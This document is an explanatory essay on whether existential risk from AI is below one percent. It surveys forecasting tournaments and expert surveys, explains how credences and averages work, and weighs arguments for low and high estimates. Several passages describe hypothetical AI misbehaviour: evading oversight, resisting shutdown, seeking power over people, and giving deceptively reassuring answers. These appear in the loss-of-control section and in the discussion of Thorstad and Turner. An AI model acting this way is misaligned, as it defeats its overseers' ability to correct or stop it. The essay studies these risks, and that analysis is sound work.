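# Is the existential risk from advanced AI below one percent? How such small probabilities are estimated and judged

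## What is being estimated and what a probability means here

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI will end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Forecasters, philosophers and AI researchers have given it probabilities ranging from far below one in a million to near certainty, and many careful forecasters put it under one percent.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about this risk for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists each person's forecasts by number instead of name. Participant 9, from the group the organisers called "concerned", gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and had the same forecast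 at the end. Participant 18, from the sceptical group, began at 0.1 percent. Both thought a catastrophe unlikely, but their starting figures differed by a factor of a hundred. Roughly speaking, Participant 9 was claiming that if the century could run many times over from 2023, one run in ten would include such a catastrophe, while Participant 18 was claiming one in a thousand.

Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. They tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group were experts in AI or its risks. They tended to start from the observation that large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

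### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Extinction is the end of the human species. Forecasters usually need a threshold they can check. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the same institute ran in 2022, extinction meant a fall in world population below 5,000, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute.

Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which covered any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorted such outcomes into four classes: humanity goes extinct, survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or reaches it in good shape and then loses everything.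 *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the examples of a war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves notes that people living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, or therefore that an existential catastrophe had happened.

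That makes the broad concept hard to turn into a forecasting question. Rosenberg and colleagues used a narrower version: extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or population below one million. A permanent dictatorship over a rich, populous world would not count. Participant 18 changed their forecast as they thought through this definition. They raised it to 0.3 percent, partly because they realised that a disaster leading to certain extinction a century or two later would qualify. They then lowered it back to 0.2 percent, partly because an economy that small would mean that at least 85 percent or so of the people now alive had died.

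The institute's forecasters define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. That is over 800 million people today, though humanity could still recover fully. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that nothing in recorded history meets this definition, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades. The University of Queensland (2026) reported a survey with a much broader definition, in which "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Experts in that survey gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody acts in the next five years. This result doesn't contradict a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, because it covers far less severe outcomes.

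### How AI could bring such an outcome about

Specialists worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence on AI's dangers. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control may occur if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down; experts differ widely on how likely that is. A system could do harm without hating anyone, as in Bostrom's 2002 example, where people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The general worry is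 that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could end up in conflict with people.

Other routes involve human choices. A state or a terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen or some new weapon. AI systems could fight one another for resources, with people as collateral damage. Societies could also hand critical systems to AI because it runs them more efficiently, and then be unable to take them back. Hadshar records that XPT forecasters raised all of these, along with the strong objection that millions of people live in very remote places, and hunting them down would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain. That objection applies far more to extinction than to global catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants put most of their extinction risk on AI that kills on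 purpose, while the sceptics thought deliberate human misuse slightly more likely.

### One set of beliefs, many numbers

An invented forecaster, Ines, pictures 1,000 possible futures that she thinks are equally likely. In 500 of them, AI that can do nearly any job as well as a person arrives by 2100. Six of those 500 end in sudden extinction before 2100. Ten end in a worldwide dictatorship that never falls, though few people die as it takes power. In another 20, AI causes a war or a plague that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the survivors rebuild. The 500 futures without human-level AI reach 2100 with no AI disaster. After 2100, AI causes extinction in 30 more of the original 1,000. Ines would have to picture 10,000 futures to find one in which extinction happens before the end of 2030.

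| Question put to Ines | Futures she counts | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percent |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 6 in 1,000 | 0.6 percent |
| Extinction by 2100, given human-level AI by then | 6 in 500 | 1.2 percent |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 16 in 1,000 | 1.6 percent |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 26 in 1,000 | 2.6 percent |
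| Existential catastrophe by 2100, given human-level AI by then | 16 in 500 | 3.2 percent |
| Extinction from AI, ever | 36 in 1,000 | 3.6 percent |

Ines never changes her mind, and her honest answers fall on both sides of one percent.

Forecasters' probabilities vary with the outcome, deadline and conditions specified. The sceptics in the 2023 study ended with a median of 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe by 2100. They gave 1 percent to AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and 30 percent to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put a global catastrophe from AI at 0.08 percent by 2030 if progress is slow and at 10 percent by 2100 if it is rapid.

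The condition deserves some care, because it separates two kinds of doubt. If a catastrophe requires human-level AI, then

P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives).

For Ines and extinction by 2100, that is 0.5 × 1.2 percent = 0.6 percent. A forecaster can reach a low figure by doubting that the technology will come in time or that it would do such harm if it came. When the XPT's organisers asked superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, so some of their optimism was about timing. The sceptics of 2023 doubted the harm instead. Their median chance of powerful AI by 2100 was already 90 percent. For someone who held both that median and the group's 0.12 percent median for risk, assuming powerful AI arrives would raise the risk only to about 0.13 percent. Faster progress in AI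 therefore does not by itself address their doubts.

### A probability for something that can happen only once

An insurer can divide the number of house fires by the number of houses to get a frequency, which describes what has happened. Nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never occurred and could occur only once. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, report that almost all scholars in the field therefore treat probability as a judgment of how likely something is, given what one knows. Such a degree of belief is usually called a credence.

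A person's credence in an event can be defined by the price they consider fair for a bet on it. For a ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, someone with a credence of 10 percent would consider $100 a fair price, whether buying or selling. At 0.1 percent, the fair price is $1. Bostrom used market odds as an illustration in 2002 but warned that they could not serve as a definition here, since nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity dies out. A person can instead compare the catastrophe with drawing the single black ball from a jar of 1,000, and change the number of balls until the two seem equally likely. Their credence is then the share of balls that are black.

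A credence can be reasonable even if the danger turns out never to have existed. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom argues that the risk was real given what people knew at the time, and they had to decide on that basis. His later paper argues similarly that a cave that might hold a hungry lion is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether it does, even if the cave is empty.

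### Reading small numbers

One percent is 1 in 100, 0.1 percent is 1 in 1,000 (odds of 999 to 1 against), and 0.0001 percent is 1 in a million. Seven tosses of a fair coin all come up heads slightly less often than 1 time in 100, ten tosses about 1 time in 1,000, and twenty tosses about 1 time in a million.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. 0.1 percent and 1 percent differ by one order of magnitude, and the starting figures of Participant 18 and Participant 9 differ by two. Zeros are easy to miscount in numbers this small, and one sceptic in the same study meant to enter one in a million but typed a smaller number by mistake. Some estimators claim to be accurate only to the order of magnitude. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10 percent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*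 quotes him as saying that his estimates are meant to "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

Forecasters often begin from a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened. This works fairly well for asteroids. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate of 1 in 10 million a year for an impact large enough to cause extinction, or about 1 in 100,000 per century, so a 0.1 percent risk from AI by 2100 would be roughly a hundred times as large. For AI, it is hard to choose which kind of event to count. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests a tiny risk, but Bostrom objects that this record includes no encounter with the new technologies. The fate of species that met a more intelligent rival suggests a large risk, though Participant 7, on the concerned side, went from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after learning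 that humans had a less bleak record of driving related species extinct than expected. The historical record also has a bias that Rowe and Beard call an anthropic shadow. No one can observe a past catastrophe that would have left no observers, so counting past disasters understates how often the worst ones occur.

### The three positions

People who put the risk below one percent argue that killing or permanently crippling all of humanity is extremely hard, that societies react to danger, and that long theoretical arguments about the future have not proved reliable. Those who put it higher argue that people are building systems that may surpass humans without knowing how to make those systems' goals safe, and that nothing in human history justifies 99 percent confidence that this will end well. A third group thinks no such estimate is reliable enough to use, and that an overconfident one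 can do more harm than no estimate.

The three camps disagree partly about method, including how to turn an argument with several uncertain steps into a single probability, how much the wording of a question affects the answer, and whether anyone can tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. They also disagree about whose past forecasts deserve trust, which events of the next few years should change minds, and whether a government or an AI company should act differently at 1 percent than at 0.1 percent.

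## What surveys and forecasting tournaments report

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions about human survival. It offered them money for good forecasts and good arguments, and gave them four months to persuade one another. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. Surveys since then have reached more people, but most have taken far less of each participant's time.

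### The tournament of 2022

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in fields relevant to existential risk. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. From June to October, in four stages, participants gave forecasts with their reasons and then revised both in teams. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommended this method for subjects where feedback comes too late to be useful. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.1 percent and expects the other superforecasters to answer about 0.5 percent and the experts about 4 percent. She enters all three numbers, and her score depends on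 how close the last two are to the groups' actual answers. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. But the score directly rewards only her predictions of the groups' answers, not her own estimate of the risk. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasoning.

Hadshar lists the medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
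|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

People usually quote the last column, where the experts' figure for extinction is eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030, the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was therefore largest for the period that was easiest to forecast.

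The superforecasters' median estimates for all causes combined were 9 percent for a global catastrophe by 2100 and 1 percent for extinction, compared with 20 and 6 percent among the experts. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4 percent against 2.13), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone (0.38 percent against 0.074).

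The superforecasters' estimate also depends on the deadline. A questionnaire after the tournament asked participants to assume human-level AI by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. Among the experts who answered, the median was 6 percent by 2100, up from 2 percent without the assumption, and 7 percent by 2200. The follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause, so some of the increase may come from other dangers.

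The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is, which arguments about machine learning would not settle.

### Four months of argument

The organisers recalled in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that they had expected deliberation to bring people closer together. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if forecasters weigh evidence carefully. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already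 think once the danger of being proved wrong is distant. They also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

Some participants offered more ordinary explanations in comments under the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the details. The teams had about a dozen members, most of them under anonymous usernames, and held all their discussions in written comments. Another participant wanted voice calls. A third suspected that team identities had made people stubborn. If they are right, the lack of movement reflects the format as much as the forecasters, and two people who still disagree after such an exchange may not have heard each other's best arguments.

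The reciprocal scores are one possible way to break the tie. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within both groups the better scorers gave lower risk estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts. Someone who trusts the method would conclude that the best forecasters in both groups put the risk well under one percent.

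The evidence for this is thin. The top fifth of the AI experts was five people. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well, so the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small circle of people who have talked about forecasting with one another for years. Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether they do over decades.

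### A new panel in 2026

The institute's newer project, LEAP, sends questions every month to a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from industry, academia and policy; superforecasters and members of the public answer as well. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, in two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

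| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. The median expert attributes about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

These figures are for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so they do not settle whether the risk of extinction is above or below one percent. The XPT allows a rough conversion, because its median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about 18 percent of its median for global catastrophe among superforecasters, and 25 percent among AI experts. If the same proportions held for the LEAP experts, their median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 would be about 0.4 to 0.5 percent with slow AI progress and about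 2 percent with rapid progress. A ratio of two medians need not match any one person's opinion, but by this estimate the pace of AI progress alone could move a typical expert's forecast from below one percent to above it.

The institute's summary gives no superforecaster medians for this question, but it does for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability of that at 70 percent, the median expert at 62 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do harm, but they and others disagree about how far it would go. In their written reasons, some LEAP forecasters expected early disasters to bring protective rules long before the toll reached a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

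### What AI researchers answer

A much larger sample comes from a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the autumn 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace and her colleagues asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.

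Other respondents saw slightly different questions. With a limit of 100 years, the median stayed at 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. Among those asked about humans' inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent. It should have been no higher than the 5 percent for AI in general, since losing control is only one way AI could bring about the outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

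The researchers' 5 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent come from questions too different to show that the researchers are thirteen times as worried. The researchers' main question had no deadline, and it included futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power over events. Grace (2025) acknowledges in *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and mentions that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

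The answers are also three years old. Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. In November 2026, a psychologist who wanted to compare AI systems with human experts still used the 2023 answers.

### A lower bar, and 241 machines

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher percentages, but for catastrophe rather than existential risk. This survey of 24 AI risks, which the University of Queensland reported, was a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. It ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who came from 37 countries according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe within five years, 21.5 percent, to AI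 systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, they put all 24 risks above 5 percent.

Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or another kind of loss rated as comparable on their scale, which is a far lower bar than in the XPT and LEAP. They acknowledge that the items on the scale may not be equally grave, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their percentages are averages of the panel's beliefs about a wide class of bad events in the near future.

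Their introduction cites the XPT for a roughly 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century but leaves out the context. That figure was the AI experts' median, and the larger group in the same tournament gave 0.38 percent.

Julian Kauk, the University of Jena psychologist with the 2023 data, gave the researchers' main question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at every reasoning setting (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median model answered 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control 88 percent of the time.

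The models' agreement near 10 percent is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people working separately would be, because the models learned from much the same text, very likely including the published polls. Surveys, experts or forecasters appear in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and counting them as new evidence would mostly mean counting the older surveys twice.

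Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as a simple echo. The typical answer rose from 7 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Models that reasoned for longer gave the same best guess but raised the upper end of their range. Neither pattern shows that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, because developers differ in how they train expensive models and price is only a rough measure of ability.

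### The spread behind a median

The one or two numbers given so far for each group hide most of the range of opinion within it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) places the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at one end of the range, with a 99 percent probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, at the other, with a probability of effectively zero. Among the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

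The XPT's published individual forecasts vary even more. For extinction from AI by 2100, seven participants entered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Among everyone else, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent. Among superforecasters, the highest forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' forecasts for 2100 varied less, mostly falling between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their forecasts for 2030 also spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The two groups' medians differ much less than the forecasts within each group do.

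A zero is a stronger claim than it may seem. Someone whose credence really was zero would give away a ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens. Most of the seven probably meant "too small to bother with", but the difference matters when anyone combines the answers.

Suppose five invented forecasters answer 0.001, 0.1, 0.4, 3 and 30 percent. The median is the middle answer, 0.4 percent. The mean is the sum divided by five, 6.7 percent. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of all five, about 0.3 percent. The table shows what happens when one forecaster changes their answer.

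| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.1, 0.4, 3, 30 | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.32% |
| The 30 becomes 60 | 0.4% | 12.7% | 0.37% |
| The 0.001 becomes 0.00001 | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| The 0.001 becomes 0 | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person's estimate. The most confident sceptic can bring the geometric mean as close to zero as they like by giving a low enough estimate. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts who use it have to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number of their choosing. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, which makes it hard to manipulate but also throws away information. If the forecaster at 30 percent has seen something the others missed, the median will not reflect it.

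Which average to use depends on why the five people disagree. Someone who thinks that one of them has the correct model, without knowing which, should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 30 percent contributes 6 percentage points by itself. Someone who thinks that all five are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, has a reason to prefer the geometric mean. For these five people, the choice determines whether the group's average is above or below one percent.

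The type of average changes the result with real answers too. The researchers' median of 5 percent and mean of 16.2 percent come from the same set of responses. Converting the XPT's forecasts of extinction from AI into yearly risks and leaving out the zeros gives a mean about 22 times the geometric mean. The median across all participants, superforecasters and experts together, is almost exactly 1 percent by 2100.

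### Who answers, and who leaves

A median also depends on which forecasters it includes, and it can shift even if none of them changes their forecast. In the XPT, the median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.38 percent among all 88 superforecasters who answered the question, but 0.225 percent among the 78 who also answered the follow-up questionnaire. Among the AI experts, the median was 3 percent for all 29 and 2 percent for the 21 who answered the follow-up.

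The tournament lost far more people than that. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out, against 51 percent of the experts. The reader argued that spending months on a forecasting contest is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an odd thing for a busy scientist to do, and that scientists who do it anyway may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. Nobody has tested this guess about the participants' personalities, but if it is right, the experts' 3 percent is higher than a fuller sample would have given.

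Ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, raise a similar worry, because many of its members regard AI as a leading danger. The organisers advertised the tournament on the movement's online forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetups, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. Membership could have made these experts more worried, through friends and shared reading, or they could have joined because they had studied the risk and become worried. The attendance figures are consistent with both explanations, so they justify caution about the experts' median but not adjusting it by any particular amount.

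Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-range questions, where predicting against dramatic change is usually right. Other forecasting crowds have given higher estimates. Hadshar lists a 1.9 percent estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median, from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts.

The survey of AI researchers drew the sharpest complaints about who chose to reply, under headlines such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and worried researchers might have been keener to reply. Grace's defence is fairly strong. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the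 questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others but gave higher risks, which would bias the result downwards. The median estimate was still 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Many respondents have barely considered the subject and still give the same answer, so committed activists cannot be producing the 5 percent. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that 5 percent is the right number, as opposed to 0.5 or 15.

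Selection can push a figure much further than this. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where its co-author Nate Soares spoke. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Respondents answered the AI researchers' question, but were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, about ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend an event on a book with that title are not a representative sample of the public, and the added assumption probably raised their answers further.

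After about an hour, the median rose to the 60 to 80 percent band. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. In the XPT, four months of debate between informed people who disagreed shifted almost nobody. The Harvard newcomers heard mainly one side, though the moderator raised objections. They also answered again before leaving the room, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares did not follow up, so nobody knows how many kept their higher estimates.

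## The case that the risk is below one percent

People who put the risk below one percent disagree with each other far more than superforecasters disagree with AI experts. The philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by power-seeking AI systems at 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million. The XPT superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, about 19,000 times as high, though the outcomes and dates don't match exactly.

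Thorstad gave his number in a review. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had divided the case for worry into six claims, each to be judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI that makes and carries out plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build it.
3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look good enough to use.
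4. Some of the unsafe ones seek power over people on a large scale.
5. They end up disempowering all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiplied to 5 percent. Thorstad's total is much lower mainly because he gave 0.1 percent to the claim about safety and 0.5 percent to the claim about complete disempowerment, while Carlsmith gave 40 percent to each. If Thorstad had given 40 percent to those two claims and kept his other answers, his total would have been 0.7 percent.

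One commenter under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* laughed at the total and told the reviewers to practise calibration. Another reader pointed out that very low credences are fine in principle, because anyone who divides their belief among millions of possibilities has to give most of them almost nothing. But the difficulty of making AI safe is an engineering question on which specialists disagree, not one possibility among millions, and 0.1 percent is a very confident answer to it.

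Yann LeCun has declined to give a number, but has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate for asteroids that would put the risk from AI below about 1 in 100,000 per century, and some asteroid estimates are ten times lower. The superforecasters disagree with LeCun. Hadshar gives their median probability of extinction by 2100 from all natural causes, including asteroids, as 0.0043 percent, and they considered extinction from AI almost ninety times as likely.

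A forecaster who puts the risk at about 0.3 percent can accept that powerful AI is coming and that some of it will have bad aims, but still believe that killing everyone would be difficult and that people could fight back. A forecaster who puts the risk at one in a million needs to be nearly certain that no such threat will arise. If there were even a 1 percent chance of a hostile and very capable AI, its chance of killing everyone would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to keep the total risk under one in a million.

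### A low starting point and speculative arguments

Most detailed stories about the future turn out to be false, and nothing has wiped out humanity so far. Sceptics therefore start with a very low probability and ask how far the arguments should raise it. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1 in 100,000. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't should raise her estimate to about 1 in 10,000. To reach 1 percent, she would need evidence that is a thousand times as likely. Sceptics doubt that reasoning about machines nobody has built can provide evidence that strong. Several XPT teams added that enthusiasts had repeatedly been wrong, over decades, about when human-level AI would arrive.

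Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues in detail that the case for catastrophe is weak. He separates three claims that other writers often treat as one: that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, that AI systems will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A dangerous AI would have to find power useful and also care so little about people that it was willing to ruin them to get it.

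Thorstad grants that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, meaning that it has aims people don't want, but it would threaten nobody. The known failures are mostly small and come from simple systems. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse failure, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would do this. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems trained on nearly all of human knowledge are unlikely to misread instructions so badly.

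That conversation doesn't show much, because a system may be able to describe what people want without acting on it, and one with bad aims would have a reason to give the same reassuring answer. Thorstad acknowledges that such deception would be hard to detect. More recent evidence about behaviour is mixed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgment that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, but also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

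Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that seeking power is normal for a goal-directed system. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI can shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among three others. If each state is randomly given a different value, shutdown has the highest value only a quarter of the time. In the other cases, an AI that maximises value will keep running. The more options a running AI has, the less often shutdown has the highest value.

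Thorstad objects that nobody assigns an AI's values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this isn't luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Training, though imperfect, also pushes a system's values in a particular direction. He then applies the counting argument to a different case. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the AI can do nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, most AIs would choose to go there and never leave. If that is right, the problem has an easy fix. If a clever AI would instead treat all of Dreamland as no better than being off, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do. Even an AI that avoids shutdown may have no interest in ruling the world.

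These are good objections to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building capable AI. They don't establish that the probability is tiny, because an argument can fail as a proof and still describe something with a 5 percent chance of happening. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who also reviewed Carlsmith's work, shared the central doubt. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called the discussion of why AI would seek power the least convincing part of the argument. He estimated the risk at 0.4 percent, 20,000 times Thorstad's estimate. Thorstad attaches no probability to the argument in his 2026 paper. He has explained elsewhere that when he calls arguments inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how badly they fail.

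The low starting point is also open to dispute. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the risk at 30 percent, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's list of steps may bias people towards low answers because it focuses on how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under that framing, safety requires many specific things to go right, so the optimist has to tell a detailed story. A consistent forecaster should get the same number from both framings. If she doesn't, her low starting point came from how she framed the question.

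### The difficulty of killing everyone

The XPT's superforecasters relied heavily on logistical arguments. One team called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people, the tournament's threshold for extinction, perhaps the most common argument against it. In the written reasons that Hadshar quotes, another team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to uncontacted peoples. Those 10,000 alone would keep humanity above the threshold. A third team compared such people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate, and a fourth asked why an AI would confine itself to Earth's resources when space has far more.

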